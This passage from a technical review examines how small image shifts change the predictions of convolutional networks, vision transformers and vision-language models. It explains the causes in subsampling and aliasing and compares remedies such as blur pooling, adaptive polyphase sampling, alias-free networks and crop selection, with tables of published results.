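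The transformer and the MLP also improved with the 4-pixel crops, but they needed heavier augmentation with random distortions, erased patches and blended images to become competitive. With it, CaiT reached 97.25% accuracy on centred CIFAR-10 images, against 97.74% for the batch-normalised ResNet-18, and withstood the shifts about as well. When Gunasekar removed every augmentation step that moves or shears the image, CaiT still reached 95.09% on centred images, but it was hardly more resistant to shifts than when trained without augmentation. High accuracy on centred images therefore does not ensure resistance to shifts, at least in small transformers.

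The range of 95.63% to 95.96% seems inconsistent with the 66.2% of the standard CIFAR-10 network above, but the two results measure different quantities, and the networks, edges and training also differ. Gunasekar looks for the position with the lowest accuracy over the whole test set, while a worst-case score uses the worst position for each picture separately. If the network fails on different pictures at the best and worst of the 289 positions, the share it gets right at both could be as low as 95.96 + 95.63 − 100 = 91.6%, and each further position could lower it again. Gunasekar chose the average as the more practical measure for typical pictures. It shows that a network has no weak region in the frame, but a given picture may still change label as it moves.

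### Crop shifts of one to nine pixels

Shifman and Weiss followed individual pictures as they shifted the crop by up to 9 pixels, or 4.0% of the width. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object always stays in view.

Their models fall into three groups. The first is ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, all with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet. The second is OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on a very large set of unlabeled images. The third is AFC, the network designed so that cyclic shifts don't change its output.

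| Model | Unshifted accuracy | Stability, 1 px | Stability, 3 px | Stability, 5 px | Stability, 9 px | Consistency, 1 px | Consistency, 9 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 69.8% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 75.2% | 96.1% | 92.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 65.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% |
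| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 84.2% | 97.6% | 95.9% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 91.1% | 87.7% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

A picture counts as stable here only if no shift in the range changes its label. For ResNet-50, a random shift of up to one pixel changes the label of 5.5% of pictures, and a random shift of up to nine pixels changes it for 8.4%. The share of pictures whose label changes under at least one shift rises much more between the same two ranges, from 13.5% to 30.2%. A typical shift in the larger range is only slightly more likely to change the label, but the range contains many more shifts that could.

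The share of images whose predicted label changes is an upper bound on the loss of accuracy. Under the worst one-pixel shift, ResNet-50 loses at most 13.5 points of accuracy and DINOv2 at most 6.5. At nine pixels, the limits are 30.2 and 15.8 points. The actual losses are smaller because the models had already misclassified some of these images before the shift.

Apart from AFC, the models in the table show stability following accuracy more closely than it follows the amount of training data. ConvNeXt-L is about as accurate as DINOv2 and at least as stable, although it learned from far less data. OpenCLIP is the least stable model at every range, but its figures are not fully comparable, since Shifman and Weiss assigned its labels by looking up the most similar pictures, while the other models had a trained classification layer. These results give little support to the hope, held by many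 researchers, that enough training data would teach a network to ignore small shifts. Gunasekar, for example, suggests that at very large scale robustness might come from dataset size. Shifman and Weiss also notice the link between stability and accuracy, and confirm it by finding that DINOv2 is less stable on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs.

### A stricter test of the internal representation

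A shift can change a lot inside the network without changing the label. Before choosing a label, a classifier turns the picture into a vector, typically of 512 to 2,048 numbers, which other programs often use directly, for example to search for similar images. Shifman and Weiss therefore also checked whether a shift changes which of 1,300 pictures of the same class is the closest match.

With DINOv2, only 62.4% of pictures kept the same match under every one-pixel shift, and 26.9% did under every nine-pixel shift. ConvNeXt-L did slightly better, at 65.6% and 29.1%, and a plain vision transformer did much worse, at 37.2% and 6.4%. AFC did best, but still fell from 89.8% to 55.0%.

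Checking whether the best-matching picture changes is a stricter test than checking whether the label changes, because the pictures are more alike than the classes. Many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes look nothing alike, so a picture of a golf ball can move a long way in the network's vector space before "water bottle" becomes the better answer. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several are bound to match almost equally well, so a tiny movement is enough to change which one matches best. If the vector never changed, neither the match nor the label could change, but the label can stay the same even when the vector moves a good deal.

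The closest match can change and still be a good one. In one example, Shifman and Weiss tried all 1,024 crops of a photograph of a baby with a lens cap. The closest match alternated between four pictures as the crop moved, and all four resembled the original. Someone using the vectors to sort photographs by subject would not notice the difference, but someone might if they were using them to recognise a particular picture.

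### Vision-language models

Most recent work on shifts concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. If the question allows only a few answers, such as "yes" and "no", researchers can count changed answers as they count changed labels, although these models are not classifiers in the narrow sense.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered yes for the original picture and no after a cyclic shift of two pixels to the left, and its answer kept changing at other small offsets. The probability of "yes" moved by large amounts instead of hovering around one half, so the model was not simply undecided.

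To measure how common this is, they cyclically shifted each picture left and right by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels. They limited pictures to 1,024 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift is 1.6% of the width of the largest ones. They turned off random sampling so that an open model's answer depends only on its input. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used the same eight shifts on newer models.

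| Study | Model | Questions | Changed answers per shifted picture | Pictures with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | NaturalBench | 8% | 24% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NaturalBench | 6% | 17% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | NaturalBench | 4% | 11% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Phi-3.5-Vision | NaturalBench | 5% | 14% |
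| Rosenfeld and colleagues | InternVL | NaturalBench | 5% | 14% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | GPT-4o | NaturalBench (560 pictures) | 8% | 19% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | NaturalBench (560 pictures) | 7% | 17% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TextVQA | 12% | 25% |
| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | SEED-Bench | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Wani and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | SEED-Bench | 9.7% | 22.9% |

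NaturalBench consists of simple questions about photographs that models tend to get wrong, TextVQA has questions about writing in pictures, and SEED-Bench is a broad multiple-choice test. On SEED-Bench, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of counting questions, but only for 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. Wani and colleagues also padded or cropped pictures by up to 16 pixels on every side. This affected 16.9% of the pictures with Qwen3-VL-2B, almost exactly as many as the shifts did.

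The changes are concentrated in a minority of pictures. If each of the eight shifts independently changed 6.2% of answers, about 40% of pictures would have at least one change. For Qwen3-VL-2B, only 16.8% do, and in those pictures, about three of the eight shifts change the answer. Confidence accounts for much of this pattern. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence in its answer and the stability of that answer under all their changes to the picture, which included rotations and overlaid text as well as shifts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was correct on 88% of the questions whose answers stayed stable, compared with 79% of all questions.

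It is unclear whether larger models are more stable. In the table, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL is more stable than the 3-billion one. Wani and colleagues report the opposite trend across all their changes, which also include rotations and text. At least one change flipped the answer for 37.6% of pictures with the 2-billion version of Qwen3-VL and 47.6% with the 4-billion version, although the larger model was more accurate. Misleading text written on the picture accounts for part of that increase, so it is weak evidence about shifts. The GPT-4o figures come from its May 2024 version, and none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

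Shift sizes are hard to compare across models because many models shrink the image before processing it. LLaVA-1.5, for example, reduces it to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of about 1.3 pixels, which also blurs the image slightly because it is fractional. Wani and colleagues accept this limitation and compare model families only by how different changes rank from most to least harmful.

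Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested far larger movements than these in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, placing objects anywhere in the frame. They found that 21 vision-language models recognised the objects better near the edges than in the centre.

### Why the average hides the flips

An influential result from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, seems to contradict all this. Their method needed convolutional networks to respond in nearly the same way to a picture and its slightly shifted copies, so that they could attack many shifted copies with the computation needed for one. To check this, they moved 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures by up to 10 pixels in each direction, plotted the average loss of each of four networks at every position, and found that the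 resulting surfaces were smooth.

Smooth averages and frequent flips are compatible. The height of such a surface at shift s is

L̄(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(Tₛxᵢ, yᵢ),

where N is 1,000 and L(Tₛxᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on picture i after the shift. Suppose the loss on each picture jumps up and down as the picture moves, and the jumps in different pictures are unrelated. The jumps in the average are then smaller by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. A surface that looks flat can consist of 1,000 jagged ones, and the surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted for single pictures, with rotation as one of the two axes, are indeed jagged.

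Wani and colleagues' counts show this happening with answers. They collected 27,944 answers from Qwen3-VL-2B to shifted versions of one set of 3,500 SEED-Bench pictures. In 694 cases a correct answer became wrong, and in 618 a wrong answer became correct. These changes nearly cancel, so average accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, even though the shifts changed at least one answer for about one picture in six.

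This also limits what Dong and colleagues can conclude from their surfaces. Their shortcut assumes that the gradient of the loss for a single picture stays nearly the same when that picture moves. A smooth average over 1,000 pictures is consistent with that assumption but does not prove it. The average does show that no position within 10 pixels is bad for pictures in general, much as Gunasekar found for well-trained networks on CIFAR-10.

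### Artificial shifts and natural change

Real camera movement rarely shifts an image by exactly one pixel. Even a crop shift, which resembles a slight turn of the camera, omits many effects of real movement, such as motion blur, new compression errors and changes in the object itself.

Those side effects can change a model's answers even when the image doesn't shift. In a small check on 100 pictures, Wani and colleagues found that Gaussian blur changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and noise 2.9%. These rates are similar to the 6.2% for shifts, although the pictures and questions came from a different dataset. So when a classifier gives different labels to two photographs taken a moment apart, the shift between them is only one possible cause.

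Neighbouring frames of a video are a more natural test. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected sets of neighbouring frames that people had judged to look alike, and counted a classifier as correct only if it labelled every frame in a set correctly. Compared with accuracy on a single frame, the median loss was 16 points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. These losses are of the same order of magnitude as the 15.5 points that the standard ImageNet network lost under the worst of 25 shifts, but this may be a coincidence, since the frames differ in much more than position.

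A classifier that does well on artificial changes may also do no better on natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and checked whether each model did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones, including those in video frames. The artificial changes were mainly corruptions, altered styles and norm-bounded attacks, so the result doesn't show how well a score on small shifts would predict accuracy on video.

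## Why does moving an image change the prediction, and can it be prevented?

Small shifts change predictions mainly because a network keeps values from only some positions as it processes an image, and which values it keeps depends on where the image lies on the pixel grid. Designers can remove this cause completely for cyclic shifts. Crop shifts also bring new content into the image, and known methods reduce failures under these shifts but don't rule them out.

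### Why a convolutional network should ignore position

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by a fixed set of weights and adds the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same everywhere, moving the image three pixels to the right moves the feature map three pixels to the right, a property called shift equivariance. Networks also apply simple nonlinear functions to each value separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These functions preserve shift equivariance as long as the shift is a whole number of pixels.

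Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. An average doesn't depend on where the values are, so the label shouldn't depend on it either. If F stands for the convolutional layers, g for the averaging and Tₛ for a shift, then

g(F(Tₛx)) = g(TₛF(x)) = g(F(x)).

Azulay and Weiss trace this idea to Fukushima, who in the 1980s designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, and claimed that moving the input did not change its final response. The argument is sound for a network that contains only these steps, but real networks contain others.

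### What breaks the argument

A filter at the border of an image reaches past the edge, and networks usually fill the area beyond it with zeros (zero padding). An object near the edge therefore has different surroundings from the same object in the middle. With filters three pixels wide, the zeros influence one more row or column with every layer, so in a deep network the effect can reach far into the image. Designs that aim for exact invariance make the filters wrap around to the opposite edge instead.

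Some older networks, such as the 16-layer VGG-16, pass their last feature maps to fully connected layers without averaging them. These layers give every position its own weights, so a feature that moves one place over is multiplied by different weights. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) tested variants of VGG-16 on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The shifts were effectively cyclic, because the gap was filled from a tiled copy of the picture. With fully connected layers, accuracy averaged over all positions was 9 points lower than on centred pictures. Replacing these layers with global averaging and a single output layer reduced the drop to 6 points, and averaging after every pooling stage reduced it to 5. The drop was still 9 points in a variant that also took features from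 every stage but flattened them, keeping each position separate.

The simplest averaging version has 82,080 trainable parameters instead of 5.2 million and was slightly more accurate across all positions (66.4% against 64%), so the extra parameters in the fully connected layers didn't improve accuracy. But averaging recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to shifts, and ResNet-50, which already ends with global average pooling, also fails on shifted images. A smaller experiment on MNIST links the remaining loss to pooling. As Alabau-Bosque and colleagues moved the digits, accuracy fell and recovered every 2, 3 or 4 pixels, matching the width of each network's pooling window.

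The regular intervals come from subsampling. To save computation, convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. The distance between the kept values is called the stride, and the strides of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a network with 134 layers, so exact invariance can be expected only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels. Zhang measured where equivariance is lost in a VGG network with five pooling layers. Every layer before the first subsampling was perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance was exact only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further subsampling doubled that number.

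Vision transformers subsample more abruptly, by cutting the picture into patches at the start. *Alias-Free ViT* points out that this is the same operation as a convolution whose filter is one patch wide and moves one patch at a time. With patches 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. Standard transformers also add a positional encoding, numbers that mark each patch's place in the picture, so even a shift of exactly 16 pixels changes the input to the later layers. Shifman and Weiss saw DINOv2's probability for the correct label oscillate as they moved the crop, and they attributed this to the patches.

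### A pooling example with eight numbers

Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a feature map, keeps the largest value in each small window. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* splits this into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits average pooling and convolutions with a stride in the same way, and attributes the problem to the second step, which always keeps the same positions whatever the image contains.

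The table follows Zhang's example, a row of eight values, before and after a cyclic shift of one place to the left.

| Step | Original | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ordinary max-pooling in pairs | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Maximum at every position | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| The same, blurred with (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5 |
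| Every second blurred value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The output of ordinary max pooling averages 0.5 before the shift and 1 after it, so a network that averages at the end gets a number twice as large from the same pattern. If the network instead keeps the maximum at every position, these values move with the input and their average stays at 0.75. The average changes only when the network discards half of them, because the half it keeps includes both zeros before the shift and neither afterwards.

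Blurring before the selection makes the average the same whether the even-numbered or odd-numbered positions are kept. The filter (1, 2, 1)/4 replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Half of each original value's weight therefore goes to even-numbered positions and half to odd-numbered ones, so both sets have the same average, here 0.75. This holds for any row with an even number of values whose ends wrap around.

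### The sampling theorem

The distortion in the example is aliasing, which also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second. By the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, samples avoid aliasing and capture a signal completely if their frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Keeping every second value therefore preserves patterns that repeat every four positions or more slowly. The row 0, 1, 1, 1 also contains a finer component that alternates from one position to the next, and subsampling turns it into a false change in the average.

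Azulay and Weiss use the theorem to show when a network with subsampling can still be invariant. Let r(u) be the response of a feature detector at position u, and let u₁, u₂, … be the positions that survive. They call the detector shiftable, a term from earlier work on signal processing, if the surviving responses determine all the others by interpolation with some fixed function B:

r(u) = Σᵢ B(u − uᵢ) · r(uᵢ).

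Adding this up over all positions gives

Σᵤ r(u) = Σᵢ r(uᵢ) · Σᵤ B(u − uᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(uᵢ),

where K is a constant, because the sum of B is the same for every surviving position. The left side adds up the whole map, so it doesn't change when the picture moves. The sum over the surviving positions can't change either, even though the individual values do. By the sampling theorem, a detector is shiftable exactly when its feature map contains no frequencies too high for the stride.

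With a stride of two, a detector that responds only when a dog's nose is exactly in the centre of its window will detect the nose on an even-numbered pixel and miss it on an odd-numbered one. A detector with a broader response registers the nose in both cases, with the response divided differently among neighbouring positions. Azulay and Weiss found that the deeper layers of modern networks respond too sharply to do this. They trained a separate classifier on the output of each intermediate layer of InceptionResNetV2. For the early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

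### What the photographs teach

Measurements by Azulay and Weiss suggest that networks learn something narrower than broad, shiftable detectors, even though randomly cropped training pictures show them many objects at slightly different positions. The researchers tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 pictures, using the crop shift and the black-frame shift described earlier. They also tried filling the frame with colours blended from the picture's edge and, in another test, kept the picture in place but enlarged it by one pixel. These changes altered the label of up to 30% of pictures. The researchers chose each change in advance, whereas a worst-case test would search for a harmful one. In the three PyTorch networks, the probability of the top-ranked class moved by an average of about 4 percentage points under a crop shift and 6 to 9 points in the black frame.

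One proposed explanation is that photographers tend to frame the same kind of subject in the same way. In ImageNet, nearly every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face, so the eyes are in about the same place and about the same distance apart. A network can classify all of these pictures correctly by learning to ignore shifts of centred close-ups, and training doesn't reward it for also ignoring shifts of a small terrier in the corner.

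Two experiments support this. In the first, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the picture inside the frame. At around 220 pixels, close to the size the networks had trained on, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At around 100 pixels, it did so about 30% of the time for the more modern networks. One pixel is also a larger fraction of a small picture, which could explain the increase instead. The second experiment avoids this problem by using ordinary crop shifts. Azulay and Weiss measured how similar each test picture was to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Unusual pictures are also harder to classify, which could explain part of the difference, but similarity to the training set predicted label changes better than another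 network's confidence did.

On CIFAR-10, they found that augmentation made networks more stable mainly for pictures prepared like the training pictures. This fits Gunasekar's finding that training with crops of a few pixels nearly removed the accuracy loss from shifts, because Gunasekar used the same borders in training and testing. Even with augmentation, then, predictions remain least stable for pictures unlike those in the training set.

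For small images, the problem can be prevented by removing its cause, subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a CIFAR-10 network without any subsampling, and shifting an image did not change the network's predictions, even when the image was shrunk and placed in a black frame, a format absent from the training data. They considered this approach impractical for larger images because every layer has to process the full grid.

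### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy is to blur before subsampling, as in the example. For max-pooling, the network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then subsamples. For strided convolutions, it computes the convolution at every position, applies ReLU, blurs, and subsamples. Earlier designers had treated blurring and max-pooling as alternatives, and preferred max-pooling because it gave higher accuracy.

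The table shows Zhang's ImageNet results with the filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16. Consistency is how often the classifier makes the same prediction for two randomly shifted crops of the same picture.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
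| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose or stayed level in every network, even though blurring discards detail. For ResNet-50, blurring raised consistency by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6. Blurring adds little computation. In a VGG network for CIFAR-10, the widest filter increased the running time by 12.3%.

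On CIFAR-10 with cyclic shifts, the gain from blurring depended on whether training used augmentation. Without augmentation, the widest filter raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and accuracy on randomly shifted images from 87.4% to 93.0%. With augmentation, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 93.2%. Under the worst cyclic shift, the network with the widest filter and no augmentation did better than the ordinary network with augmentation. When Zhang let training adjust the blur filter, consistency fell by about a percentage point for the five-value filter, presumably because ordinary training rewards correct predictions but not stable ones.

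Blurring also helped against changes other than shifts. On ImageNet-C, the average error of ResNet-50 fell from 60.6% to 58.1%. This gain is larger than the 0.9 points gained on unmodified pictures, so it doesn't come from better ordinary accuracy alone. The improvement was greatest for noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, which add fine detail that a blur suppresses, while motion blur became slightly more harmful. On ImageNet-P, the rate at which the label changed between neighbouring frames fell from 7.9% to 6.9%. For the translation sequences, it fell from 4.9% to 3.8%.

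These improvements don't fully solve the problem. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks, shifting an image by one pixel inside a frame could still change the label about 15% of the time, and shifting the crop of an unusual picture could change it up to 20% of the time.

They attribute this to the nonlinear functions that follow the blur. In the eight-number example, blurring gave 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 four times after it, with the same average. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.8 and applies ReLU. The original then gives 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and the shifted version gives all zeros, so the averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss construct a similar case in which the filter removes all excess frequencies perfectly, so a better blur can't solve the problem on its own.

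### Letting the content choose the grid

Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) uses the image's content to choose which values to keep, so the choice shifts with the image, but it doesn't remove the aliasing. With a stride of two, a row splits into its even-numbered and odd-numbered values, called polyphase components, and a two-dimensional map splits into four components. Ordinary subsampling always keeps the same component. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) describes APS as keeping the component with the largest norm.

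In the example, the maximum at every position was 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which splits into the components (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). APS keeps the larger, (1, 1, 1, 1). A one-step shift only swaps the two components, so APS still keeps the same one. The output is stable, but it doesn't represent the row faithfully because its average is 1 instead of 0.75. If the filters wrap around the edge, the same reasoning applies at every layer, so the network gives identical answers under all whole-pixel cyclic shifts, even before training.

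Stability alone is easy to achieve. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling* gives the example of a network that always outputs zeros, which is perfectly invariant but useless. The paper therefore trains a small component to choose which values to keep, instead of fixing the rule in advance. In Shifman and Weiss's comparison of published results, a ResNet-18 reaches 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet with APS and 69.1% with the learned choice, both with 100% cyclic consistency. *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling* adds another learnable version, after finding that networks whose pooling favours the maximum more strongly tend to be less shift-invariant.

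The guarantee covers only shifts by whole pixels. A half-pixel shift produces new pixel values instead of rearranging the old ones, so the components are different and the prediction may change.

### Removing aliasing altogether

*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) extended the guarantee to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. It treats each feature map as samples of a continuous curve and requires every layer to act as if it worked on the curve itself. Convolutions already do this. Before subsampling, the network takes the map's Fourier transform, which expresses the map as a sum of waves, and sets all frequencies above the permitted limit to zero.

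Nonlinear functions are harder. ReLU has a sharp corner, and representing a corner exactly takes waves of unlimited frequency, so no finite grid is fine enough. Michaeli and colleagues therefore replace the usual function with a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns. Squaring a wave produces a constant and a wave of twice the frequency:

cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt).

Squaring a feature map at most doubles its highest frequency. If the original grid can carry frequencies up to B, squaring can therefore produce frequencies up to 2B. To make room for them, the network first interpolates the map onto a grid at least 1.5 times as fine. At 1.5 times, the sampling frequency is 3B, so frequencies between 1.5B and 2B are still too high for the grid and show up falsely between B and 1.5B. After squaring, a filter removes everything above B, including these false frequencies,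 and the network returns to the original grid. The averages at the end of the network therefore equal the averages of the continuous curves, which don't depend on where the samples lie.

The network, called AFC, is a modified ConvNeXt and the model that Shifman and Weiss tested against crop shifts. Besides the polynomials, it needs filters that wrap around and a different way of rescaling signals, which lowered accuracy slightly. Shifman and Weiss list its published ImageNet accuracy as 82.11%, well above the 74.9% they measured on their own sample.

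*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the same approach to a transformer called XCiT. It replaces the patch cutting with a short series of convolutions that shrink the picture gradually, filtering before each step, and omits the positional encoding. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines patches, needs more care. A standard transformer compares every patch with every other and passes the scores through a nonlinear function. The alias-free version compares channels, which are the separate features computed at each position. For two channels i and j it calculates

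Σᵤ Kᵢ(u) · Vⱼ(u),

where K and V are two learned combinations of the channels and the sum runs over all positions u. When the picture moves, both factors move together and the sum stays the same. The network can process these sums in any way it likes, then use them as weights for channels that still move with the picture.

Polynomials reduced this model's accuracy too much, so it keeps a standard nonlinear function between the interpolation and the filter, which makes its invariance only approximate. The table compares it with the ordinary XCiT and a version that uses APS. Both grids have 169 positions. The whole-pixel grid covers cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, and the half-pixel grid covers shifts of up to 3.

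| Model | Unshifted accuracy | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst case, whole-pixel grid | Worst case, half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, ordinary | 70.4% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, APS | 68.4% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small, APS | 81.3% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
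| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

Testing on a half-pixel grid makes APS look more robust than it is, because APS gives the same answer at any two positions that differ by whole pixels. The 169 positions therefore produce at most four different answers per picture, and a finer grid would probably find more failures. The alias-free model loses at most about one point, and its ordinary accuracy hardly changes. However, it takes far longer to train. The small version took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the ordinary model and 98 for APS. The Fourier transforms account for most of the difference.

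Researchers are still looking for exact methods that need less computation. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) replaces the downsampling step with Gaussian-weighted summaries, which also blur the input to that step. The paper claims exact invariance at each layer without adding learnable parameters.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these proofs assume cyclic shifts. They don't apply to crop shifts, which replace some of the content, so the two images are no longer shifted versions of the same signal. In Shifman and Weiss's test of AFC's internal representations, for example, at least one of the one-pixel crop shifts changed the closest match for about 10% of photographs.

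The methods still help in cases their guarantees don't cover. With the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, the closest match changed for 41% of photographs in the same test. The alias-free transformer was also more accurate under the worst crop shift of up to six pixels than ordinary XCiT, the APS version and three other transformers. Removing aliasing eliminates one cause of changed answers but leaves the network's sensitivity to new content at the edge.

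### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss take a different route for crop shifts, which requires no change to the network and no retraining. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, works as follows:

1. Give every possible crop of a fixed size within the picture a score that depends only on the pixels in that crop.
2. Discard crops at the edge of the range, and those that don't score higher than all eight neighbouring crops.
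3. Pass the highest-scoring crop that remains to the classifier.

If a small shift leaves the winning crop in view and no newly visible crop beats it, the classifier receives the same pixels as before and must make the same prediction. The crop need not be centred on the object. One of the two scoring rules multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division by a constant. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to bright or dark regions of a certain size.

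The method comes with a bound on how often the chosen crop can change. A picture n pixels wide has m = n − k + 1 positions for a crop of width k in each direction. Shifting the picture by up to Δ pixels either way brings Δ new positions into view on one side and removes Δ on the other. Over all allowed shifts, m + 2Δ positions per direction appear at least once, and m − 2Δ are visible every time. If the highest-scoring crop of the whole larger set is among those that are always visible, it wins under every shift. When the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability of this is the ratio of the two areas:

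P(no allowed shift changes the crop) ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

For a 256-pixel picture, a 150-pixel crop and a one-pixel shift, m is 107 and the bound is (105/109)², or about 93%. With the usual 224-pixel crop, m is 33 and the bound drops to (31/35)², or about 78%. Smaller crops give a stronger guarantee but contain less of the picture.

The bound assumes that every position is equally likely to be selected, which is only roughly true of real pictures, and it describes a share of pictures, not any particular one. It is also conservative, because a classifier often gives the same answer to two different crops. For a fair comparison with ordinary models, Shifman and Weiss started from 224-pixel pictures and selected 140-pixel crops, for which the bound is 91.0%. The following results use the Mexican hat filter and the worst one-pixel crop shift.

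| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, crop selection | Same label, ordinary | Same label, crop selection | Same closest match, ordinary | Same closest match, crop selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.4% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 62.4% | 95.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.9% | 94.4% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 72.9% | 89.8% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 94.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 65.8% | 85.4% | 97.8% | 57.0% | 94.6% |

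Shifman and Weiss call the drop in accuracy modest, which is fair for DINOv2 (1.7 points) but less so for the two ConvNeXt models (about 5 points). DINOv2 with crop selection is more accurate than AFC and keeps the same closest match more often (95.1% against 89.8%).

If crops may wrap around the image edge, the method always gives the same prediction under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, because every shifted version contains the same set of crops. DINOv2 reaches 83.93% accuracy with wrapping, almost the same as without it. Neither version guarantees the same prediction under fractional shifts, which change the pixel values and therefore the scores.

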